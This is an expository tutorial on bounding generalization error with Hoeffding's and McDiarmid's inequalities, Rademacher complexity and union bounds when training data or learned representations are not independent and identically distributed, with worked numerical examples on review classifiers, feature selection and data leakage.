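# Rademacher complexity and covering numbers as tools for bounding generalization when training data are not independent and identically distributed

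## Generalization bounds and the role of independence

A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. The simplest bounds assume that the training examples are independent draws from a single source and that the predictor (the rule that turns an input into an output) does not depend on those examples. Ordinary machine learning practice breaks both assumptions. Engineers tune a feature extractor on the same data that later train a classifier, build millions of training pairs from a few thousand items, and train models on streams in which one item influences the next.

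Rademacher complexity and covering numbers are two ways of measuring how rich a set of predictors is. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best predictor in the set can match random plus and minus signs on the sample. The covering number is the smallest number of predictors such that every member of the set lies within a distance ε of one of them. Using either tool on dependent data requires repairing particular steps of the standard proof, so that proof comes first.

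### Risk and the generalization gap

A classifier labels product reviews as positive or negative, and its makers have $n = 10{,}000$ correctly labeled reviews. Write $z_i$ for the $i$-th review together with its label, and $S$ for the whole sample. A loss function $\ell(h, z)$ measures the error that predictor $h$ makes on example $z$. In classification it is usually 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, but other losses are useful when some errors are worse than others. Seldin (2025), in the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a fire alarm for which a missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false call-out costs 2,000. The formulas below assume losses between 0 and 1, which can be arranged by dividing every loss by the largest possible one.

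The risk of $h$ is its expected loss on a new example, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the sample:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_z[\ell(h,z)], \qquad \hat R_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h,z_i).$$

The generalization gap is the difference $R(h) - \hat R_S(h)$. If the classifier mislabels 800 of the 10,000 reviews, its empirical risk is 0.08. If it would mislabel 11% of all future reviews, its risk is 0.11 and the gap is 0.03. The makers can compute the empirical risk but not the risk, because they do not know the distribution that reviews come from, so they want a bound on the gap.

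The standard theory assumes that the sample is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution, without influence from the others. According to *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, by Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, independence means that each new observation brings as much information as it can, and identical distribution means that all the observations are informative about the same phenomenon. New examples must also come from the same distribution as the sample. Seldin illustrates a violation of this requirement with a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter.

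Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that nobody can verify these assumptions, even in principle. They first derive bounds without probability, using an error term that measures how close the new data are to the old, and then use statistics to describe when that term is small. Their objection is fair, because a bound stated with 95% confidence has that confidence only under an assumed model of how the data arrive.

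### A predictor fixed in advance

Suppose the makers wrote down a keyword rule before they collected any reviews. Its losses on the 10,000 reviews are then 10,000 independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean $R(h)$, much like flips of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that the average of such numbers falls far below its mean:

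$$\Pr\big[R(h) - \hat R_S(h) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Call the right-hand side $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0, so with $n = 10{,}000$ the gap is at most $\sqrt{3.0/20{,}000} \approx 0.012$. A rule that errs on 8% of the sample then errs on at most 9.2% of all reviews. A two-sided bound, which also limits how far the empirical risk can exceed the risk, replaces $1/\delta$ with $2/\delta$ and raises the bound to 0.0136. Halving the bound takes four times as many reviews.

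The formula does not depend on the complexity of $h$. The margin is 0.012 for both a keyword rule and a network with a billion weights, provided that both were chosen without using $S$.

### Choosing a predictor by looking at the data

Hoeffding's inequality does not cover learning, where $h$ is chosen because it does well on $S$. Bousquet and colleagues explain that each predictor has a small set of misleading samples, with total probability at most $\delta$, but the set differs from one predictor to the next. A sample that gives an accurate estimate of one predictor's risk may underestimate another's, and minimizing empirical risk tends to select a predictor whose risk is underestimated.

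Seldin gives an extreme example of this. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are $2n$ students, and the candidates are all $2^{2n}$ possible tables from ID to answer. Some table fits a sample of $n$ students perfectly, so its empirical risk is 0. But at least half the students are not in the sample, and the table can do no better than guess for them, so its risk is at least 1/4. Wrongly applying Hoeffding's inequality would give a risk below 0.012.

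In a milder case, closer to ordinary use, the makers have a million classifiers that each label reviews by independent coin tosses, so every classifier has a risk of 0.5. On 10,000 reviews, their empirical risks scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.005. About 8,000 of them fall below 0.488 by luck, and the lowest is near 0.476. Someone who picks the best classifier and adds 0.012 will report a risk of at most 0.488, when the true risk is 0.5.

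The union bound repairs this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so it is enough to allow each of $K$ predictors a failure probability of $\delta/K$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $K$ of them satisfy

$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $K$ equal to one million, $\ln K$ is 13.8 and the margin is $\sqrt{16.8/20{,}000} \approx 0.029$. The error bound for the best coin-tosser is now 0.505, which holds because its true error is 0.5. The margin for a million candidates is only 2.4 times the margin for one, because $K$ enters through its logarithm.

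*Beyond Task Success* (2026), a paper on how models reuse learned representations, applies the same two-line argument to a finite set of decoders and shows that the decoder with the lowest empirical risk has a risk within twice the (two-sided) margin of the best decoder in the set. One margin allows for the chosen decoder's empirical risk being below its true risk, and the other for the best decoder's empirical risk being above its true risk. The margin is much smaller when the candidates include a perfect predictor and the chosen one makes no mistakes on the sample, a case Zhao (2026) treats in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A predictor with risk $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, and the bound becomes $(\ln K + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, or 0.0017 for the million candidates.

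Held-out reviews remain i.i.d. conditional on everything that happened in training, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them as if the predictor had been fixed in advance. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) relies on this property for its bounds for classifiers on learned features. However, held-out reviews do not train the model, and the property holds only while nobody uses them to choose anything. Seldin warns that calling them a "test set" does not protect them, since a team that compares two finished classifiers on the test set and keeps the better one has used it for selection.

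### Uniform bounds and the largest gap

The union-bound result is a uniform bound, one that holds for all predictors in a class $\mathcal{H}$ at once and therefore for whichever of them training returns. Proving a uniform bound amounts to controlling the largest gap in the class,

$$\Phi(S) = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big(R(h) - \hat R_S(h)\big),$$

and $\mathcal{H}$ has to be in place before the data arrive.

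The union bound becomes too loose to be useful when the number of predictors $K$ is large. A linear classifier with 100 weights, stored at 32 bits each, is one of $2^{3200}$ possible predictors, and the union bound gives a margin of 0.33. With 1,000 weights the margin is 1.05, which is vacuous because it exceeds the largest possible loss. With real-valued weights, $K$ is infinite. The union bound counts every predictor separately, even though most are nearly identical to others. A covering number instead counts neighbourhoods of similar predictors, and Rademacher complexity avoids counting altogether.

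Both tools usually work alongside an inequality of Colin McDiarmid's. In words: if a quantity depends on many independent variables, and changing any single one of them can move it only a little, then it rarely lands far from its mean. In symbols, if replacing the $i$-th of $n$ independent variables changes $f$ by at most $c_i$, then for every $t > 0$

$$\Pr\big[f - \mathbb{E}f \ge t\big] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

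Hoeffding's inequality is the special case in which $f$ is an average. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, apply McDiarmid's inequality to the largest gap. Replacing one review moves every empirical risk by at most $1/n$, so it moves $\Phi$ by at most $1/n$ as well, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\Phi(S) \le \mathbb{E}[\Phi(S)] + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

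The last term is 0.012, the same as for a single predictor, regardless of the size of the class. Choosing a predictor from the class loosens the bound only through $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S)]$, the average size of the largest gap. Rademacher complexity controls that average through symmetrization, which compares $S$ with an imagined second sample, called a ghost sample, that stands in for the unknown distribution.

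Rademacher bounds are easier to extend to data that are not identically distributed than to data that are not independent. McDiarmid's inequality requires independent variables but not identically distributed ones, and the same is true of the rest of the argument, because each ghost example only has to come from the same distribution as the example it replaces. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) considers data that arrive in rounds, each with its own distribution, and proves that independence suffices for a Rademacher bound on the gap between the average loss and its expected value over all the rounds.

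### How training data stop being i.i.d.

Three different situations go under the name of dependent data, and they damage the proof in different places.

Sometimes the raw data are i.i.d. but the features are not. Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 reviews, uses it as a representation (a map from raw inputs to features), and then trains a head, the predictor on top of those features, on the same 10,000 reviews. The reviews are still independent, but each feature vector now depends on all of them, and so does the class of linear heads on these features. The proof fails because it requires a class fixed before seeing the data. *Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations* (2026) calls this "same-sample representation selection" and lists among its causes fine-tuning, end-to-end training, and the choice of an adapter (a small trainable add-on to a model) or of a checkpoint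 (a saved copy from some stage of training). A bound that takes the representation as given ignores the effect of this selection, which can be large. For example, picking the features that best match the labels on the full sample can make pure noise look predictive.

Training on pairs causes a different problem. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether two reviews express the same opinion, using all 49,995,000 pairs from a set of 10,000 reviews. The reviews are i.i.d., and the class can be fixed in advance. But the pairs are not independent, because each review appears in 9,999 of them, and one wrongly labelled review affects all 9,999. Hoeffding's inequality requires the terms in the average to be independent, and symmetrization uses the same assumption when it gives each term its own random sign. Treating the pairs as independent in Hoeffding's inequality would wrongly give a margin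 of 0.00017. McDiarmid's inequality still applies if its variables are the reviews. Replacing one of the $n$ reviews affects a fraction $2/n$ of the pairs, and the last term of the bound is about 0.024.

In a dependent sequence, the data influence one another. On a shopping site, for example, people who write later reviews have read earlier ones. McDiarmid's inequality, which requires independent variables, then does not apply. We also cannot swap one review for a ghost copy and keep the others fixed, since a different fiftieth review might have changed the fifty-first. Suppose each block of ten consecutive reviews repeats a single opinion. The sample then contains 1,000 independent opinions, and the margin for one fixed predictor grows from 0.012 to 0.039. The effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give the same guarantee, is 1,000. Real dependence usually fades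 gradually with distance in the sequence, which makes the effective sample size harder to find.

Holding out the latest reviews, as Seldin suggests for time-ordered data, helps to show whether opinions drift, but the held-out reviews still depend on one another and on the training set. Measurements of physical systems have the same problem. *Prediction Limits and Koopman Closure of Geometry-Induced Soft State Abstractions* (2026), which deals with predicting how a system's state evolves, requires mutually independent evaluation pairs for its main bound and gives a separate formulation for independent trajectories whose observations depend on one another. The independent unit in that formulation is the trajectory, so for 100 trajectories of 100 observations each, the $n$ that is safe to use in Hoeffding's inequality is 100, and the margin is 0.12.

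## What changes when the representation is computed from the whole dataset

Training on learned features has two stages. The makers of the review classifier first run some procedure on the whole sample $S$, with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, and obtain a representation $\varphi_S$. They then compute the features of the same $n$ inputs and train a head $g$ on the pairs

$$(\varphi_S(x_1), y_1),\ \dots,\ (\varphi_S(x_n), y_n).$$

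The finished predictor is $h(x) = g(\varphi_S(x))$. The subscript is there because a different sample would have given a different map.

In many ordinary practices, engineers let the training sample shape the set of available predictors. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) lists several. Engineers use the sample to choose a regularization (a penalty on complicated predictors), a feature transformation or a data normalization, or to narrow a family of predictors. In deep learning they learn the representation and the predictor from the same examples, and in ensemble learning they sometimes set the weights of the combined models on the data that trained those models. Statisticians have an older name, double dipping, for naively using the same data to select a question and to answer it. According to *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), Koopmans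 voiced the concern in 1949, and Breiman called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992.

### What happens to the training pairs

If the first stage ignores the order of the examples, or shuffles them at random, the $n$ pairs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. All training pairs then have the same distribution, but Hoeffding's inequality also requires the pairs to be independent and a new example to share their distribution.

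Subtracting the sample mean is a simple case in which both conditions fail. Let the inputs be numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, let $\bar x$ be their average over the sample, and let $\varphi_S(x) = x - \bar x$. Each training input is included in the average, so its feature has variance $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)$, while the feature of a new input has variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. The training features also sum to zero, so any $n-1$ of them determine the last, and any two have covariance $-\sigma^2/n$. With 10,000 examples the two variances differ by 0.02%, which hardly matters.

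The difference is harder to write down for a deep network. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) prove bounds that depend on how many directions the learned features occupy. Under an extra condition that links the directions seen in training to those in the population, they can compute that number from the training sample alone. They leave open how to verify the condition from the regularity of the features.

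### Keeping the best of 10,000 random features

Suppose a dataset has 100 inputs, each described by 10,000 random bits, and a coin toss decides each label. As a predictor of the label, each bit has a true accuracy of 50%. The first stage keeps the bit that agrees with the labels most often, and the head predicts that bit's value.

For a single feature, the number of agreements has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and the chance of 69 or more is about 0.00009. Among 10,000 features, the expected number that do this well is 0.9, and the best one agrees on about 69 examples on average, for an empirical risk of about 0.31. With $n = 100$, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is $\sqrt{3.0/200} \approx 0.122$, so someone who forgot to account for the selection would certify an accuracy of at least 57%.

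The misapplied inequality fails on practically every dataset of this kind, not just an unlucky 5%, because about 60 of the 10,000 features have 63 or more agreements, and any of these would get a guaranteed accuracy above 50%. The union bound over all 10,000 features raises the margin to $\sqrt{(9.2+3.0)/200} \approx 0.247$ and lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 44%, which is consistent with the true accuracy of 50%.

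The training pairs again differ from new ones. The selected bit matches the label with probability 0.69 on a training example and 0.50 on a new one, although the bit by itself is equally likely to take either value in both cases. The training pairs are also dependent. Across datasets, the number of training examples on which the selected bit matches the label has a standard deviation of about 1.5. It would be 4.6 if the 100 pairs were independent and each matched with probability 0.69.

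A similar effect occurs with medical data. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) used blood samples from 59 people, 40 of them with Parkinson's disease, and 22,277 measurements of gene activity per person. The study kept the 50 measurements that best separated patients from controls, trained a linear classifier on them, and tested it by cross-validation, in which each fifth of the people in turn serves as the test set. The AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random patient above a random control (0.5 for guessing), was 0.998 when all 59 people were used to choose the measurements and 0.711 when only the training people were. The cohort is tiny, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.10 to 0.48, but even an error of 0.10 is serious. The classifier was not trained on the test people in either case,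 so the inflation came from their influence on the representation.

### How much one example can move the representation

Mean subtraction and feature selection both break independence, but feature selection does so much more severely. We can measure the difference by how far the representation moves when we replace one example. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, replacing one moves the sample mean by at most $1/n$, so the features of every other example also move by at most $1/n$. In the coin-flip data, the selected feature usually leads the runners-up by only one or two agreements, so replacing one example can cause a different feature to be selected. The selected bit then changes for about half of all new inputs.

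Experiments on real tabular data show the same contrast, though they measure how much test scores are inflated when test rows help shape the features, rather than the gap between training loss and risk. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared clean and contaminated cross-validation on 2,047 datasets. Including the test rows in normalization changed the AUC by 0.000 on average, and by 0.005 on subsamples of 50 rows. Picking the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised it by 0.040. Roth estimates that the normalization bias is of order $p/n$ for $p$ features, which is about 0.01 for the median dataset. Feature selection had little effect at typical sizes but added 0.018 where $p/n$ exceeded 0.1, and $p/n$ is 100 in the coin-flip example.

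Target encoding falls between the two extremes, at a point that depends on how many examples share a category. It replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of the examples in that category, so each label in a category of $c$ examples has a weight of about $1/c$ in its own example's feature. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, added a random categorical feature unrelated to the labels to eight datasets and computed the averages before splitting off the test set. The AUC of a logistic regression rose by 5.87 percentage points with about two examples per category and by 0.61 points with fifty. In Sharma's main benchmark, global scaling changed the AUC by −0.01 points.

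A first stage that ignores the labels can still bias the evaluation. Sharma cites work by Moscovich and Rosset in which label-free preprocessing biased validation scores, sometimes upward and sometimes downward. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found no inflation when they kept the measurements with the highest variance, but their linear classifier scored at chance with and without contamination. With 1,000 such measurements, its penalty had shrunk every coefficient to zero, so its score could not have shown any effect of contamination.

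### Splitting the sample

The most direct remedy is to compute the representation on one half of the data, $S_1$, and train the head on the other half, $S_2$. Conditional on $S_1$, the examples in $S_2$ are i.i.d., and so are their features, which have the same distribution as a new input's features. Every bound for a fixed representation then holds with $n/2$ in place of $n$. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025), a paper on statistical inference with AI predictions, runs its fitting steps on separate folds for this reason. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) also trains the first layer on one set of samples and the second on a new set.

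Halving the sample multiplies the margin by $\sqrt 2$, so for a fixed head and 10,000 reviews it grows from 0.012 to 0.017. The representation also gets worse because it is learned from fewer examples. Suppose we replace one of the 10,000 random features with a real one that agrees with the label 75% of the time. Selection on all 100 examples finds the real feature about nine times in ten, but the union bound then guarantees an accuracy of only about $0.75 - 0.247$, or 50.3%. Selection on 50 examples finds it about four times in ten, because the best random feature typically agrees with the label on 38 of the 50, as many as the real one. When selection on 50 examples finds the real feature, the bound from the other 50 guarantees about 58%.

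Using every example in both roles recovers some of the loss. *Escaping Parameter Space* divides the data into five folds and trains a network on each set of four, so the remaining fold stays i.i.d. for that network. The network to be deployed is trained on all five folds, so the bound has to connect it to the others. The bound adds three rates, each with its own margin: the held-out error of a classifier that labels an input by a vote among its nearest neighbours in feature space, the rate at which that classifier and the fold's network disagree, and the rate at which the fold's network and the full network disagree on unlabelled inputs from outside the sample. For a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the total came within 8.0 percentage points of the test error. When the representation is learned beforehand from other images, only the first rate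 remains, and the best such model had a bound of 1.4% and a measured error of 0.9%.

Different random splits can also give widely different answers, as Fava (2025) points out in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*. Fava therefore averages over many splits. This brings the dependence back because the splits share observations, so Fava proves a new central limit theorem to handle it.

Splitting the data has a further drawback that does not appear in the formula with $n/2$. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analyse two steps of gradient descent on the first layer of a network. If the second step uses a fresh batch, the layer can learn only directions along which the target has a linear component. If it reuses the first batch, it can also learn other directions, given suitable step sizes. Reusing data can therefore change which features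 a network learns, not only how precisely it learns them. The result does not directly measure the effect of splitting data between the representation and the head, because their split is between two updates of the representation.

### Bounding every representation that could have been chosen

A uniform bound does not require splitting the sample. It covers the composed class, the set of all predictors formed by any allowed head on any allowed representation, just as the union bound covered all 10,000 features. The probability that any predictor in the class has a gap larger than the margin depends only on the class, the distribution and $n$, so nobody has to know how the data influenced the choice of predictor. Training may pick it at random, by gradient descent or by deliberately searching for the most misleading member of the class. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states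 the requirement that, for any sample, the algorithm must produce a hypothesis in the class.

The class must contain every representation that any possible sample could produce. If the makers choose among twenty text encoders that other people trained on other data, they have twenty representations to cover. If they choose among twenty checkpoints of a network that they trained on the reviews, they have far more than twenty to cover, because other reviews would have produced other checkpoints. Foster and colleagues warn that the union of the predictor sets over all possible samples can be so rich that the bound becomes uninformative.

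A short calculation shows when covering the alternatives is cheaper than splitting. With $K$ representations and $M$ heads, both fixed in advance, the two margins are

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

the first for the uniform bound and the second for an even split. They are equal when $K = M/\delta$. For one fixed head at 95% confidence, the uniform bound is tighter with fewer than 20 representations. With a rich family of heads the break-even point is much higher: roughly, the uniform bound is tighter as long as a representation takes no more bits to describe than a head. Fine-tuning a large network under a small linear head is far on the wrong side of that line, at least when we simply count predictors. Rademacher complexity and covering numbers can do better than counting.

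Sometimes the cover adds nothing to the bound. A linear head with a free intercept, applied to mean-subtracted inputs, computes $w\cdot(x - \bar x) + b = w \cdot x + (b - w\cdot\bar x)$, which is a linear classifier on the raw inputs. The set of available predictors is therefore the same for every sample, and the ordinary bound for linear classifiers applies unchanged.

### Using the stability of the first stage

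One can also keep all the data and avoid paying for the whole composed class, by bounding only the sample-dependent hypothesis set, the predictors still available once $S$ has fixed the representation. This requires the knowledge that a uniform bound does without. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, find that almost all the bounds they cover share one template, the square root of

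$$\frac{\text{complexity of the set} + \text{dependence of the set on the data} + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The second term usually measures how much information the set carries about the sample, and it is intractable for the optimizers used in practice. Recent work replaces it with stability, a limit on how far the set can move when one example changes. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends Foster and colleagues' version of stability to randomized training algorithms.

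McDiarmid's inequality gives a looser bound when the representation is computed from the whole dataset, because replacing one example can also change the loss of each available predictor. If that change is at most $\beta$, Foster and colleagues show that the largest gap changes by at most $1/n + 2\beta$, instead of the $1/n$ for a fixed class, and the confidence term grows by a factor of $1 + 2\beta n$. For mean subtraction, with a head and a loss that do not magnify changes in the features, $\beta$ is $1/n$ and the factor is 3. With 10,000 reviews, the confidence term rises from 0.012 to 0.037, and the richness of the heads adds a separate term. For the feature selector, replacing one example can change the selected feature and raise a loss from 0 to 1, so $\beta$ is 1. With 100 examples, the factor is 201 and the confidence term alone exceeds 24.

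## Rademacher complexity over representations and heads together

A uniform bound over all combinations of representation and head holds no matter how training chose the representation, but it is loose if it depends on the number of combinations. Rademacher complexity depends instead on how much the predictors' outputs differ on the sample, so a thousand nearly identical predictors contribute little more than one.

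### Matching random signs

Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of real-valued functions of an example. In a generalization bound it is usually the loss class, which contains the function $z \mapsto \ell(h,z)$ for every predictor $h$ in $\mathcal H$. Toss a fair coin for each example and let $\sigma_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ accordingly. The empirical Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F$ on the sample $S$ is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(z_i)\Big],$$

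and the expected Rademacher complexity is its average over samples, $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_S[\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)]$. The supremum stands inside the average, so each pattern of signs gets its own best function.

Suppose three classifiers have losses $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ on two examples. The table gives $\frac12(\sigma_1 f(z_1) + \sigma_2 f(z_2))$ for each of the four sign patterns.

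| Signs | Losses (0,0) | Losses (0,1) | Losses (1,1) | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| −, + | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −, − | 0 | −1/2 | −1 | 0 |

The complexity is the average of the last column, 3/8. Each of the other columns averages to 0, so a class with a single classifier has complexity 0. Adding a fourth classifier with losses $(1,0)$ raises the complexity to 1/2, the maximum for losses of 0 and 1. Seldin's tables from student ID to birthday have complexity 1/2 at every sample size, because every pattern of losses comes from some table.

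Bandeira and colleagues motivate the definition of Rademacher complexity by splitting the sample at random into two halves and comparing a predictor's average loss on each. If $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ on one half and $-1$ on the other, the difference is $\frac2n\sum_i\sigma_i f(z_i)$. A class is rich in this sense if, for most splits, it contains a predictor that does much better on one half than the other.

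Constants differ between papers because the definitions differ. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) uses $2/n$ instead of $1/n$ and takes the absolute value of the sum, so even a class containing a single classifier has positive complexity. It also shows that one sample and one draw of the signs are enough to estimate this version. For functions with values between −1 and 1 and $n = 10{,}000$, the estimate is within 0.054 of the true value with 95% confidence. Computing the estimate is difficult because the supremum requires finding the member of the class that best matches the signs, which is a hard optimization problem for most interesting classes.

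### Proof of the bound

The standard theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the loss class of $\mathcal H$. McDiarmid's inequality has already supplied the last term, by limiting how far the largest gap $\Phi(S)$ can rise above its mean. That step requires the $n$ examples to be independent of one another. It remains to show that $\mathbb E[\Phi(S)]$ is at most $2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$.

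Draw a ghost sample $S' = (z'_1,\dots,z'_n)$ independently of $S$, with each $z'_i$ from the same distribution as $z_i$. The risk of a predictor is its expected average loss on $S'$, so $\Phi(S)$ is the supremum over $h$ of an expected difference between two averages. A supremum of expectations is at most the expectation of the supremum, and therefore

$$\mathbb E[\Phi(S)] \le \mathbb E_{S,S'}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell(h,z'_i)-\ell(h,z_i)\big)\Big].$$

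The ghost sample has to be independent of $S$, but the examples within $S$ could still depend on one another at this point.

Exchanging $z_i$ with $z'_i$ for a single $i$ changes the sign of the $i$-th term of the sum for every $h$. The expectation on the right stays the same for two reasons. First, the two exchanged examples are independent draws from one distribution, and independent of all the others, so the joint distribution of the $2n$ examples is unchanged. Second, the exchange does not change the class $\mathcal H$. The first reason fails in a dependent sequence. The second fails when the representation depends on the sample, because replacing a training example changes $\varphi_S$ and with it the set of predictors inside the supremum.

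If one exchange leaves the expectation alone, so does any combination of exchanges. We can therefore put any signs $\sigma_i$ in front of the terms, and average over all $2^n$ sign patterns:

$$\mathbb E[\Phi(S)] \le \mathbb E_{S,S',\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(\ell(h,z'_i)-\ell(h,z_i)\big)\Big].$$

The supremum of a difference is at most the supremum of the first term plus the supremum of the negated second term. The first supremum, averaged over $S'$ and the signs, is $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$. The second also averages to $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$, because $-\sigma_i$ has the same distribution as $\sigma_i$. Their sum, $2\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$, gives the factor 2 in the theorem.

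Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote the whole argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They assume i.i.d. data for the ghost-sample argument and only independence for McDiarmid's inequality, although exchanging real and ghost examples also works when the examples are independent but come from different distributions. The formalization also made explicit that the supremum must have a well-defined expectation, a condition that textbooks usually leave implicit and that can fail when the supremum is over uncountably many random quantities. Sonoda and colleagues prove the theorem for countable classes and extend it to families whose outputs vary continuously with their parameters.

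The expected complexity depends on the unknown distribution, but the makers of a classifier can work with the empirical one. Replacing one example moves $\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)$ by at most $1/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it as well. Allowing each of the two uses of the inequality a failure probability of $\delta/2$ gives

$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + 2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

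For 10,000 reviews and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.041, compared with 0.012 in the version with the expected complexity.

### Computing the complexity

The calculations below hold the sample fixed and treat only the signs as random, so they remain correct however dependent the data are. Dependence can, however, invalidate the theorem that connects the complexity to the risk.

For a finite class, the usual tool is a lemma that the literature attributes to Pascal Massart. Let $A$ be a set of $N$ vectors in $\mathbb R^n$, each of length at most $r$. For any $\lambda > 0$, the exponential of $\lambda\,\mathbb E\max_{a\in A}\langle\sigma,a\rangle$ is at most the sum over $a$ of $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda\langle\sigma,a\rangle}$, and each of these terms is at most $e^{\lambda^2r^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives

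$$\mathbb E\max_{a\in A}\langle\sigma,a\rangle \le r\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

If the losses are 0 or 1, we can subtract 1/2 from each without changing the complexity, because the random signs have mean zero. The loss vectors then have length $\sqrt n/2$, and the complexity is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$, where $N$ is the number of distinct loss patterns on the sample. $N$ may be far smaller than the number of predictors.

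For the million coin-tossing classifiers, the lemma gives 0.026, so the full margin is $2\times0.026 + 0.012 \approx 0.065$, compared with 0.029 from the union bound. Part of the difference comes from the factor 2. In the example with 100 inputs and 10,000 random features, the labels are coin tosses, so matching labels and matching signs are the same problem. The complexity and the average largest gap are both about 0.19, but the theorem bounds the gap by 0.38. Rademacher complexity is useful for infinite classes and for classes with many similar members, but it doesn't replace the union bound on short lists. Local Rademacher complexity, a refinement, restricts the supremum to predictors with small loss and can be much smaller.

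The contraction lemma removes the loss function from the calculation. Suppose that the loss on each example depends on a real-valued score $f(x_i)$, and that it changes by at most $L$ when the score changes by 1. The complexity of the losses is then at most $L$ times the complexity of the scores. Bandeira and colleagues prove this one example at a time. Write $\phi_n$ for the loss on the last example as a function of the score, and $U(f)$ for the signed sum over the other examples. Averaging over $\sigma_n$ alone leaves

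$$\tfrac12\sup_{f}\big[U(f)+\phi_n(f(x_n))\big] + \tfrac12\sup_{g}\big[U(g)-\phi_n(g(x_n))\big].$$

The two loss terms differ by at most $L\,|f(x_n)-g(x_n)|$. Since $f$ and $g$ range over the same class, we can swap them if needed to make the difference positive, which replaces $\phi_n(f(x_n))$ with $L f(x_n)$. Repeating this step for every example replaces all the losses. If Rademacher complexity is defined with an absolute value, as in Bartlett and Mendelson, the factor is $2L$ instead of $L$, and the loss must be zero at score zero.

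The zero-one loss jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. The standard replacement is the ramp loss, which is 1 for scores on the wrong side of the boundary and falls linearly to 0 at a distance $\gamma$ on the right side. It is never smaller than the zero-one loss and has $L = 1/\gamma$.

Linear heads have a particularly simple complexity. Let the head compute $\langle w,\varphi(x)\rangle$ with a weight vector of length at most $B$, and let every feature vector have length at most $\Lambda$. For given signs, the best weight vector points in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_i\varphi(x_i)$, so the supremum is $B$ times the length of that sum. The expected squared length is $\sum_i\|\varphi(x_i)\|^2$, because the products of different signs average to zero, and this is at most $n\Lambda^2$. Hence

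$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S \le \frac{B\Lambda}{\sqrt n}.$$

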